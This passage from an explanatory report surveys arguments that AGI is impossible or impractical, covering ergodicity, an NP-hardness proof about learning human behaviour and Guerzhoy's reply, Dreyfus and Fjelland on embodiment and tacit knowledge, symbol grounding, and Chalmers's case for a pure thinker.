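Here *f*(*xᵢ*) is the program's answer to example *i*, *yᵢ* is the right answer, and *ℓ* measures how far apart they are. The engineers want a low expected error on new cases. Statistical theory can guarantee this under suitable conditions, one of which is that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case has the same probability in both. The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes. For example, a program trained to predict journey times may fit last year's traffic perfectly but be wrong by an hour on the day a bridge closes.

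Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, so the future distribution always differs from the past one. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces, and that no machine can learn it.

Landgrebe and Smith's own example counts against inferring that a process is unlearnable because it is non-ergodic. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds of the gamble can estimate the two factors and the chance of heads, then calculate both averages. This is possible because the coin never changes, even though the player's wealth is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack such regularity. In that case the obstacle to learning is the lack of stable patterns, and they have to show separately that human behaviour lacks them. Some human behaviour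 plainly has stable patterns, since they accept that language models have learned mostly correct syntax.

The lack of a guarantee also does not make success impossible. Someone who learned to drive in Lisbon has no guarantee of driving safely in Glasgow, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. Most such drivers manage, because the brakes work the same way and other drivers still want to avoid a collision. How well a learner copes with a change depends on how much stays the same and whether the learner has learned those parts. Changes of distribution do cause real problems for machine learning systems, but experiments are needed to measure how serious they are.

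Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will not cope with sequences of words absent from their training material. They cite SWE-bench Pro, a 2025 test of software engineering that used code unavailable to the public. Leading models solved roughly 23% of its problems when it came out, compared with more than 70% on an older test whose problems and solutions were on the internet. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the new problems were also longer and harder. The gap suggests that the older scores overstated the models' abilities, but a system that could do nothing new would have scored close to zero.

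People face the same difficulty as machines, since each person learns from a single history that will never repeat itself. Landgrebe and Smith grant that human brains cope with this, so a physical system can learn from its past and still act sensibly in a future that differs from it. They reply that a computer, unlike a brain, needs a mathematical model. The argument then depends on their general thesis about complex systems, and ergodicity adds little to it.

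Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, allow that machines can partially emulate a complex system, as a weather forecast does. Rapaport thinks that a partial model may be all an intelligent system can have. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that thinking has to ignore most of the world, because a creature that ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition, an intelligent system can manage without the guarantee. Rapaport also notes that the argument concerns only one way of building AI. Some researchers want to write common-sense knowledge into a program as explicit symbols instead of having it learn everything from statistics.

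### A proof that learning would take too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant much more than Landgrebe and Smith do. They assume that the mind is computational and that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but claim that nobody could find such a program by learning from data in a realistic time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with the ways people might behave in them. The examples contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves roughly as people do.

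"Roughly" sets a very low bar. For each situation *s*, let *B_s* be the set of behaviours that a person might show, out of a set *B* of possible behaviours. A program that chose at random would pick a human-like behaviour with probability |*B_s*|/|*B*|. Ingenia's program *A* has to beat that only slightly:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *n* is the length of the description of the situation, and the margin *ε*(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If *n* is 1,000, the margin is 1/*n*², and a fifth of the possible behaviours are human-like, then a program that chooses a human-like behaviour 20.0001% of the time is good enough. Ingenia does not have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of success also does not shrink too fast as *n* grows.

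Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, which here means NP-hard. A problem is tractable if some method solves every case of it fast, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that fast, as it can check a completed sudoku. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) raises the question of whether AI might prove it. Because Ingenia's method may use random choices, the result needs the related assumption that random choices don't make NP-hard problems tractable.

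The proof starts from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of *n* zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to decide which. This is hard because a simple rule can produce labels that look random, much as a cipher turns a plain message into apparent nonsense. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 paper by Hirahara, *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, for the result that the problem is hard.

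Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could feed it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. If the best program clearly beat guessing, a predictive rule would exist; if not, there would almost certainly be none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if nobody can do that, Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

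Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual use but fails rigorous tests. They add that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to solve the whole problem.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The argument's weak point is the distribution *D*, which changes meaning partway through, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program could generate. The strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble anything people do, so a method could learn human behaviour very well and be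 useless on them. The proof supports only the claim that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions are not learnable. The journal that published the proof later published Guerzhoy's objection, in 2026.

Guerzhoy applies the proof to the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, instead of to human behaviour. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks were doing it successfully by 2012. It would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

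The same kind of gap appears with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a fast method always works if the formula is a list of conditions with at most two terms each. To show that a particular formula is hard, one has to look at its structure. The same goes for human behaviour, which also has structure, since chess moves follow the rules of chess and sentences follow grammar. Hirahara and Nanashima have since characterised, without any unproven assumption, the distributions of sequences from which efficient prediction is possible. Nobody has shown whether human behaviour is among them, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is learnable.

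His objection also undermines the claim that the result is a lower bound on the real difficulty. Perfect data makes Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle every possible data distribution may make it harder, so nobody can infer from the result how hard the real task is.

Van Rooij and colleagues note that people can generate endless new thoughts and, with pen and paper, are generally assumed to be able to carry out any computation. This might help to repair the proof, because human behaviour may then include the hard distributions. For example, someone who encrypts a message by hand with a secret key produces letters that no learner could predict. Guerzhoy replies that this failure is not interesting, because the learner has not seen the key. If the data included the person's working, the task might become much easier. He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary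 algorithms, rather than familiar ones that are probably available as computer code. A human onlooker could not predict the encrypted letters either, so a machine does not need to predict them to count as AGI.

A few hard cases would not save the theorem, because Ingenia's program only has to beat chance on average. It is also hard to believe van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems must fall short of such a low standard. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so a chatbot that replied sensibly one time in a thousand would be far above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem is about growth, and that performance will collapse in more complex situations. That is possible, but the proof does not show how complex the situations would have to be, or that performance would collapse in the ones people actually face.

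Any repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method. No method outperforms any other when averaged over all possible problems, but a method whose assumptions suit a particular problem can do far better on it. For example, convolutional networks detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. Researchers may never find the right assumptions for general intelligence, though Guerzhoy knows of no proof that they can't.

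Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable and P ≠ NP, evolution must have succeeded through exponentially unlikely luck. This is evidence against Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program might take exponential work to find. It is weaker evidence about learning from text, because evolution did not work from samples of human behaviour, and it had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms.

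### What each argument would establish

If the argument from ergodicity were sound, a machine could not, even in principle, learn general intelligence from past examples, however much data or computing power it had. AGI itself could still be possible, because a suitable program might exist and someone might find it another way. Landgrebe and Smith need their wider thesis about mathematical models to rule this out.

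If someone repaired the intractability proof, it would establish a computational impossibility. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves call the task possible in principle but provably infeasible, which makes it impractical by this report's definitions. The result would apply to finding a program from samples of human behaviour, and it would still depend on the unproved belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. It would also concern machines that behave like people, and AGI does not require human-like behaviour.

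## The argument that intelligence needs a body, a childhood and a culture

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the main obstacle to general intelligence in machines was their lack of a body or a childhood, which plays no part in either of the arguments about learning. He argued that everyday intelligence depends on skills and a sense of what matters, which people acquire by moving about, growing up and living among others, and which nobody can write down as rules.

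The RAND Corporation, a research institute, hired Dreyfus as a consultant in 1964, when AI researchers were very optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the chess program Simon had helped write lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

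### The cyclist's rule

Tacit knowledge is knowledge shown in skilled action that its owner cannot fully put into words. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term in 1958, and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, which brings the wheels back under the rider. The cyclist then does the same on the right, and so moves along a series of small curves. A bicycle that leans at an angle *θ* while travelling at speed *v* stays in balance if it follows a curve of radius *r*, where

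1/*r* = *g* tan *θ* / *v*²

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second, a lean of 5 degrees calls for a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius has to be about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not make them ride better. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, quotes Polanyi's later conclusion that "we can know more than we can tell".

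The formula describes what the cyclist achieves, but the cyclist does not use it. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) makes the same point about the planets, which move according to differential equations without solving them. He thought AI researchers had overlooked this distinction when they assumed that rules can describe any orderly behaviour, and that a computer can then produce the behaviour by following those rules.

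The assumption is correct for cycling. A computer with a tilt sensor and a motor on the handlebar can use a formula like this one to keep a bicycle upright. A physicist can state the rule even though the cyclist cannot, so knowledge that is tacit in a person may be explicit in a machine. Dreyfus therefore needed to show that for some abilities nobody could write the rules.

### Why the rules run out

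Dreyfus's main example of such an ability was seeing what is relevant. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that left them out would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice. Dreyfus thought that people keep these possibilities at the edge of awareness without checking them one by one.

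A programmer might try to solve the problem with rules about contexts. A knife means one thing at dinner, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight, so the program first has to recognise the context. A rule can identify the context by certain features, but which features matter depends on a wider context, which needs its own rule. Dreyfus argued that this regress could stop only if some objects or words always meant the same thing, as a red spot on one stickleback always signals mating time to another, but he found no such objects or words in human life.

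Dreyfus argued that people escape the regress because they are always already in a situation and carry their sense of it from one moment to the next. He gave the body a large part in this. If you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake, the first sip tastes like neither. You soon guess that it is milk, and you don't consider petrol, because you are at a meal and already have some idea of what to expect. Dreyfus argued that such bodily expectations have three features that no program of the time had. They are partly indefinite, they give the details their meaning, and they carry over from one sense or limb to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface with a hand or a foot. What matters in a situation also depends on a person's needs, and he thought both biology and culture shape those needs.

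Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, harshly criticised Dreyfus's reasoning in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an essay republished by The Daily Papert. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. The criticism is fair where Dreyfus infers a permanent limit from the failures of AI in his day. Dreyfus's regress argument is better, but it works only against programs that use explicit rules about facts to recognise every context.

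Dreyfus's claim was narrower than people often remember. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were sufficiently like those of a human being. He asked only whether a digital computer could control one. In 1965 he accepted that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, but objected that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. His final verdict in 1972 was that the human way of being in a situation is "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". Despite the words "in principle", this is a practical limit, because it applies only to techniques that were conceivable at the time.

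### Five stages of skill

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an expert in operations research, described five stages through which people move from rules to skill, and illustrated them with chess.

A novice chess player applies rules to features that anyone can identify without understanding the position, such as the number of pieces on each side. An advanced beginner starts to notice features that depend on the position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player copes with the growing number of considerations by choosing a plan. A proficient player sees at a glance what matters most in the position, such as an attack on the king, but still has to work out what to do. An expert sees the right move without having to work it out.

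In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) saw no reason to think that experts still unconsciously follow the rules they learned as novices. Experts who go back to those rules become slow and clumsy. Dreyfus and Dreyfus used this view to explain the disappointing record of expert systems, programs that engineers built by interviewing experts such as doctors and turning their answers into rules. An expert who has to state rules can offer only something like a beginner's knowledge, so the program performs worse than the expert.

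The model describes people, and it doesn't follow that a machine must go through the same stages. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by examining an enormous number of positions, without needing an expert's intuition. This counts against Dreyfus's pessimism about chess programs more than against his central argument, since he had classed chess as a formal game that a computer could play in principle. Unlike chess, the everyday situations that he thought rules could not capture have no fixed setting and no complete list of possible actions.

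### Networks that learn without rules

Neural networks changed the argument because their designers do not have to write rules about subjects such as knives or dinners. The computer still follows instructions exactly, but those instructions only cover multiplying and adding numbers. It needs no further rule to apply them, so the regress never starts.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed the change because they thought networks fitted their account of skill much better than rules did. They expected networks to show some intelligence, but they saw a new problem. A network has to generalise from its examples to new cases, and it may do so in a way no human would. They retold what they called a legend about an early network that the US army trained to spot tanks among trees. It did very well on the original photographs but failed completely on new ones. The original ones with tanks were taken on a sunny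 day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

The brothers concluded that a network must share the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation if it is to share our sense of a reasonable generalisation. The tank story doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The examples didn't settle which difference mattered, and photographs of tanks in all weathers would have helped. Today's language models have neither a brain's architecture nor a human upbringing, yet a model asked for a knife at a birthday party will normally assume that someone wants to cut the cake. Models still generalise oddly at times, but they have learned a great deal about relevance from the writing of people brought up in a culture, which is a kind of second-hand socialisation. The brothers themselves thought that networks might generalise more like humans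 if training moved from rules to whole situations, as human learning does.

Speech recognition is a good test of the earlier argument about the body. In 1972 Dreyfus called it the most striking example of a skill that depends on grasping the whole before the parts, because listeners can hear the same sound as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. He thought only beings with bodies could do this, and that further progress towards a machine that typed what people said was unlikely. Phones now routinely transcribe speech using networks that learned from recordings, so he was wrong that the skill required a body. He was right, though, that lists of features would not be enough.

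Dreyfus still held to the wider argument in 1992, when he reissued his book as *What Computers Still Can't Do* and kept the chapters on the body, the situation and human needs. In a 2007 essay he considered "Heideggerian AI", named after the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Researchers in this field tried to build systems that respond directly to their surroundings instead of consulting an internal model. Dreyfus thought it had failed, because the systems reacted to features their designers had fixed in advance rather than learning what was significant. He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain learns to recognise smells. But he argued that, to find the same things significant as people do, a machine would need a detailed model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He saw no realistic chance of anyone building such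 a model, which is again a claim about what is practical.

### Fjelland's version

The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived the argument in 2020 and drew the stronger conclusion that AGI is impossible in principle. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Human-like intelligence requires tacit knowledge of the everyday world, and neural networks can have tacit knowledge only of idealised worlds.
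2. It requires causal knowledge, which depends on intervening in the world.
3. It requires an understanding of other people, which depends on sharing a world with them.
4. Computers do not grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world, so they cannot meet these requirements.
5. So computers cannot have human-like general intelligence.

Fjelland concedes in the first premise that the program AlphaGo showed computers can handle tacit knowledge. Expert players of the board game Go often cannot say why a position is good, except that it has "good shape". AlphaGo, which learned from human games and from playing against itself, beat one of the best of them in 2016. But Fjelland thinks computers can handle tacit knowledge only in the abstract world of mathematical science, because people select their data and the data in the end consist of numbers.

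Go does take place in an idealised world, with fixed rules and nothing hidden, but a recording of someone talking in a noisy kitchen comes from the real world, even though a computer stores it as numbers. Fjelland himself says that networks learn to recognise cats in pictures much as people do, from examples, without a complete list of criteria. His evidence that computers fail in ordinary conversation was also weak. He asked a chatbot called Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It answered correctly and called the question dumb, but could not explain why it was dumb. Mitsuku relied on handwritten patterns, so its failure supports what Dreyfus said about rules but is little evidence about networks. Current chatbots can easily explain what is odd about the question.

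### Causes and interventions

Fjelland's case for the second premise starts from the difference between correlation and cause. Google once estimated the spread of flu from the searches that people made. In 2013 its model reported twice as many visits to doctors as the official figures, probably because it had learned to detect winter as well as flu. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Storms are more likely when a barometer's needle is low, so

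P(storm | needle low) > P(storm | needle high)

but nobody can cause a storm by pushing the needle down. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(storm | do(needle low)) for the probability of a storm when someone sets the needle, and this can differ greatly from the probability when someone merely sees that it is low. Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie hold that a machine with human-like intelligence must answer causal questions as easily as a three-year-old does. Fjelland agrees, and adds that computers cannot do this because they have no bodies with which to intervene.

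His own examples show that people can learn about causes without intervening. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, the physician John Snow compared households by water company. Cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 households supplied by a company that drew its water from a polluted part of the Thames, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by a rival. Snow had not assigned anyone to either company. Researchers studying smoking and lung cancer also had to compare people who had already chosen whether to smoke. Bakshi notes that Pearl's mathematics can answer questions about interventions from observations alone, given the right assumptions about what causes what. People may need interventions to arrive at those assumptions, but a person or a machine can read about someone else's experiment.

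Computers can also intervene. A software agent looking for a fault can change one line of a program, run it again and see whether the error disappears. John Stuart Mill recommended this method of finding causes by comparing two cases that are alike in every respect but one, and Fjelland quotes him with approval. A website's software can run a randomised trial on people by showing each visitor one of two versions of a page at random and measuring which version leads more of them to buy something. Neither system has a body in the ordinary sense. These examples refute the claim that a system must have a body to intervene, though they do not show that software could learn everything about causes that a child learns by dropping and pushing things.

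A system that can intervene may still reason poorly about causes. Bakshi reports that leading models up to early 2026 got nearly full marks on the correlation questions in CLadder, a test of causal reasoning. They did considerably worse on interventions and on counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. Their scores also fell when researchers renamed the variables, which suggests the models relied partly on familiar wording. Bakshi thinks neural networks may yet overcome these weaknesses, so he does not treat the scores as evidence of a limit in principle.

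### Growing up and belonging

Fjelland supports the third premise with a story from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist listens to a series of terrified, suicidal and sleepless patients, but they all get worse despite his efforts. We then learn that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and that his patients are prisoners there. The camp explains their condition in a way that studying their brain chemistry would not have.

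The story shows that understanding people requires knowing their circumstances, but it is less clear that it requires similar experience. Most readers have never been in a concentration camp, yet they grasp the point from a single word. Fjelland replies that they understand it, to some degree, because they too live in the human world and have been afraid or trapped. He may be right, but the story doesn't show whether someone could gain the same understanding from many other people's accounts. He also admits that people cannot fully understand lives very different from their own, so general intelligence cannot require full understanding.

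Even if the other three premises are true, Fjelland's case for the fourth does not show that AGI is impossible in principle. He writes that computers will never acquire human-like intelligence "as long as" they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. He would have to show that no computer could ever meet these conditions, but he argues only that computers do not meet them now. Dreyfus was more careful. He asked whether programmers could make a computer behave like a child and work its way up to intelligence, and answered that the question went beyond the psychology and computing of his day.

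A machine may not need a childhood of its own. A simulation of an adult's brain would include the traces of a childhood that the machine never had. Engineers already rely on the same principle when they copy a trained neural network onto a second computer, which then has the skill without having gone through the training. A life history may be the only practical way to first produce certain abilities, but that does not mean every system with those abilities must have lived through one.

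### What a bodily history might add

Bakshi defends a weaker claim than Fjelland's. He argues that bodily experience supplies structures of thought that training on language alone cannot. But he thinks the stronger claim, that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent, "goes beyond the available evidence".

Bakshi's case rests on the order in which people learn. Babies handle objects before they can talk, and the psychologist Jean Piaget described how they build their first concepts through action. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that abstract ideas keep traces of this early physical experience. For example, people speak of grasping an argument, and of prices going up, as a pile does when someone adds to it. AI developers have usually worked in the opposite order. Even recent models that control robots mostly start with text and pictures from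 the internet and learn about movement afterwards, which Bakshi says inverts human development.

The difference is real, but its consequences are uncertain. People learn the concept of "more" through piles and full cups, but there may be other ways to learn it. Bakshi's weaker claim concerns only language and doesn't address what a system might gain from images, simulations or its own trial and error.

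Bakshi treats the body and culture separately, because someone with a perfect body could still learn nothing from earlier generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has described small, isolated populations that lost their ancestors' technologies once too few people remained in contact to pass on the skills. Bakshi infers that much of human intelligence lies in the process of handing knowledge on. He says language models have the products of that process but do not take part in it. He accepts that it is harder to show that a general intelligence must take part in the process than to show that it needs the products. Models are also less separate from the process than they were, since people now publish text and code that models have written, and both people and later models learn from them.

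Bakshi also predicts that no single advance in design will bring proportional gains, within one generation of models, on both tasks that depend on a body and tasks that do not. One model that improved equally on both, without special training for either, would prove him wrong. If the prediction holds, that would suggest that bodily skill and abstract reasoning are largely separate. Robots would then be harder to build, but it would be more plausible that a system could reason well without a body.

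## Whether thought needs senses

A language model that learns only from text has never seen, heard or touched the things it writes about. Many philosophers and AI researchers think that its words therefore have no meaning for it and that it cannot really think. If they are right, general intelligence requires sensory input.

### Words defined by other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) describes trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words. He thought that someone who already spoke another language might just manage it, as people do when they decipher ancient scripts, by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. But he thought nobody could learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, because they would never find out what any of the words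 stood for.

He argued that a program that only manipulates symbols is in this second position. People can interpret its symbols, as they can the words in a book, but nothing in the program connects the symbols to things in the world. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

Not every word needs its own connection to the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first seeing one. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) estimates how much of a vocabulary can be learned from definitions in this way.

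"The Latent Structure of Dictionaries" treats a dictionary as a network, with arrows from each word to the words it helps define. Repeatedly removing words that define no remaining words leaves a kernel of about 10% of the dictionary. The smallest set of words that could define all the rest is about 1%, or roughly 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000. Someone who learned those words from experience could in principle learn the others from definitions, but a program that has only text has learned no words from experience.

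Harnad's solution was to give the machine senses. It would store the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, and a neural network would learn which features distinguish a horse from a donkey. The word "horse" would then be linked to horses, and words defined using "horse" would be linked to objects through it. So his argument supports the claim that meaning requires sensory input, but he also describes how a machine could meet that requirement.

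### The octopus and the coconut catapult

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They separate the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers can use them to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out what the speaker is using it to communicate. A model trained only on text gets countless expressions but never the things speakers use them to communicate, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it trains on.

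Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting the replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, but when she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, it can only offer stock praise, because it does not know what coconuts or ropes are. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help. GPT-2, a language model of the time, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

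The story supports two claims, that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own and that it would eventually give itself away. The second matters more for AGI, because AGI concerns what a system can do, and it has held up badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus had only overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes building instructions and advice about bears. Bender and Koller had already argued that the amount of text makes no difference, because people constantly say new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that learns general patterns does not need to memorise a reply to every message.

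Bender and Koller also limited their argument to training on form alone. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from code with tests that show what a program should output for a given input. Many current models learn from images and trial and error as well as text, so the argument as stated does not apply to them.

Senses may not solve the problem of meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a neural network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But it would still be learning from records of other people's dealings with the world, as a language model does. Linking a word to an image only links one representation to another, which doesn't explain why the image represents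 football.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that causes and history connect a system's internal states to the things they represent. Certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because edges make them fire and because evolution selected them for responding to edges. When they fire with no edge present, they therefore misrepresent what is there. Text also carries information about the world, through the people who wrote it, and developers adjust language models according to people's ratings of the models' answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can give some language models the same kind of connection to the world, and that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They do not claim that the models understand anything.

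*Understanding AI* (2024) argues that language models already understand language in an elementary sense. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad is surprised by what ChatGPT can do but still denies that it understands. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on the issue.

### A thinker that never sensed anything

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) addresses the general claim behind these arguments, which he calls the sense-thought thesis: "Thinking requires having had the capacity to sense." More precisely, necessarily, anything that thinks at a time *t* could sense at *t* or earlier. Under the thesis, someone who has lost all their senses can still think because they once had them.

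The thesis that thought needs senses covers every possible thinker, human or not. Thomas Aquinas held that everything in the human intellect was first in the senses, but he would have rejected the thesis because he believed that angels think without senses. Chalmers also defines sensing broadly, so that a thinker senses if it receives input from the world, has rich sensory experience or uses picture-like representations. This makes the thesis easier to defend because it rules out fewer thinkers.

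Chalmers's argument against it runs as follows:

1. We can conceive of a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense.
2. If we can conceive of something, at least on first reflection, then it is possible unless some further consideration defeats the inference.
3. No such consideration defeats it here.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

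In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air. His eyes are covered, he feels no breeze, and his limbs are spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed, though he would know nothing of his limbs or of anything outside him. The man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he might feel the position of his body. At most, the thought experiment shows that someone can think without using their senses.

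Chalmers imagines an AI system that has no inputs or mental images and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The usual proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so none of its prime factors are on the list. The proof doesn't seem to depend on how anything looks or feels.

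### What might defeat the argument

People can be wrong about what is possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, but if water is H₂O, no such water could exist. Thinking might likewise have a hidden nature that involves sensing. The arithmetical AI would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking is so tied to human beings, and adds that schminking would be as good as thinking in many ways. That is enough for anyone interested in AGI, because a schminker's proof about primes would be just as valid.

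Chalmers considers five theories that might supply such a hidden nature. Each has a weak version about *some* thoughts and a strong version about *all* thoughts. Only the strong version would rule out a pure thinker, since a being that could think only about arithmetic would still be one.

The weak version of concept empiricism is that some concepts are partly sensory, which is easy to accept for the concept of red. The strong version is that every concept is partly sensory, including the concept of the number two. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have defended the strong version for human beings. Chalmers thinks the evidence is against them for mathematical concepts, and notes that even Barsalou allows that an AI might have concepts with no sensory basis.

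Externalism holds that what someone is thinking depends partly on their surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. When people there say "water", they are talking about XYZ, even if their brains are in the same state as ours. This supports the weak version, since thinking about water seems to require some connection to water. The strong version would need a similar example for thoughts like "two plus two is four", and it is hard to see how their content could depend on the thinker's surroundings.

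In their extended mind thesis, Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that a notebook someone relies on constantly can be part of that person's mind. A stronger version of the thesis would make all thinking depend on such tools. But Clark and Chalmers argued for their version by comparing these tools with processes inside the head, so they assumed that some thinking needs no tools.

The last two theories concern the body and movement. Their weak versions say that bodily processes or motor actions are part of some thinking, as they might be when a dancer works out a step, while their strong versions extend this to all thinking. Chalmers cites recent reviews that favour the weak versions. Arithmetic may well require mental acts, such as carrying a digit, but these don't seem to require the ability to move a limb.

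Chalmers says his arguments are far from conclusive. Something can seem conceivable and still be impossible. For example, the idea of a program that could tell whether any other program will ever stop contains a contradiction that is easy to miss. The idea of a pure thinker might have a similar flaw that nobody has noticed. But a defender of the sense-thought thesis has to identify that flaw, and evidence that *human* thought depends on the senses doesn't show that all thought must.

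The argument also leaves open how a pure thinker could come about. Chalmers thinks a human born without any senses, including bodily ones, would very likely never learn to think. A pure thinker might have to start with its abilities already in place, like Avicenna's man or a copy of a trained neural network.

### What it could not fully grasp

A pure thinker could think about much more than numbers. Chalmers sees no reason it couldn't think "I think, therefore I am", or think about objects, causes, laws and chance. It could even form scientific hypotheses about the outside world, as long as they were purely structural, for example that there are three quantities related in a certain mathematical way. But it would have little evidence for them, because it could observe nothing except perhaps its own thoughts.

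A language model is in a better position, since it receives text. Chalmers compares it with a "pure thinker/talker", which understands and produces language but has no other senses, though he does not claim that language models are such thinkers. Language would let a thinker/talker learn from testimony and connect its words to particular things. When someone reads about Barack Obama in a newspaper, a chain of causes runs from Obama through the reporter to the reader, who can then think about him without having met him.

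| Subject of thought | Pure thinker, with no input | Thinker/talker, with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, logic, its own existence | Yes | Yes |
| Cause, law, chance | Yes | Yes |
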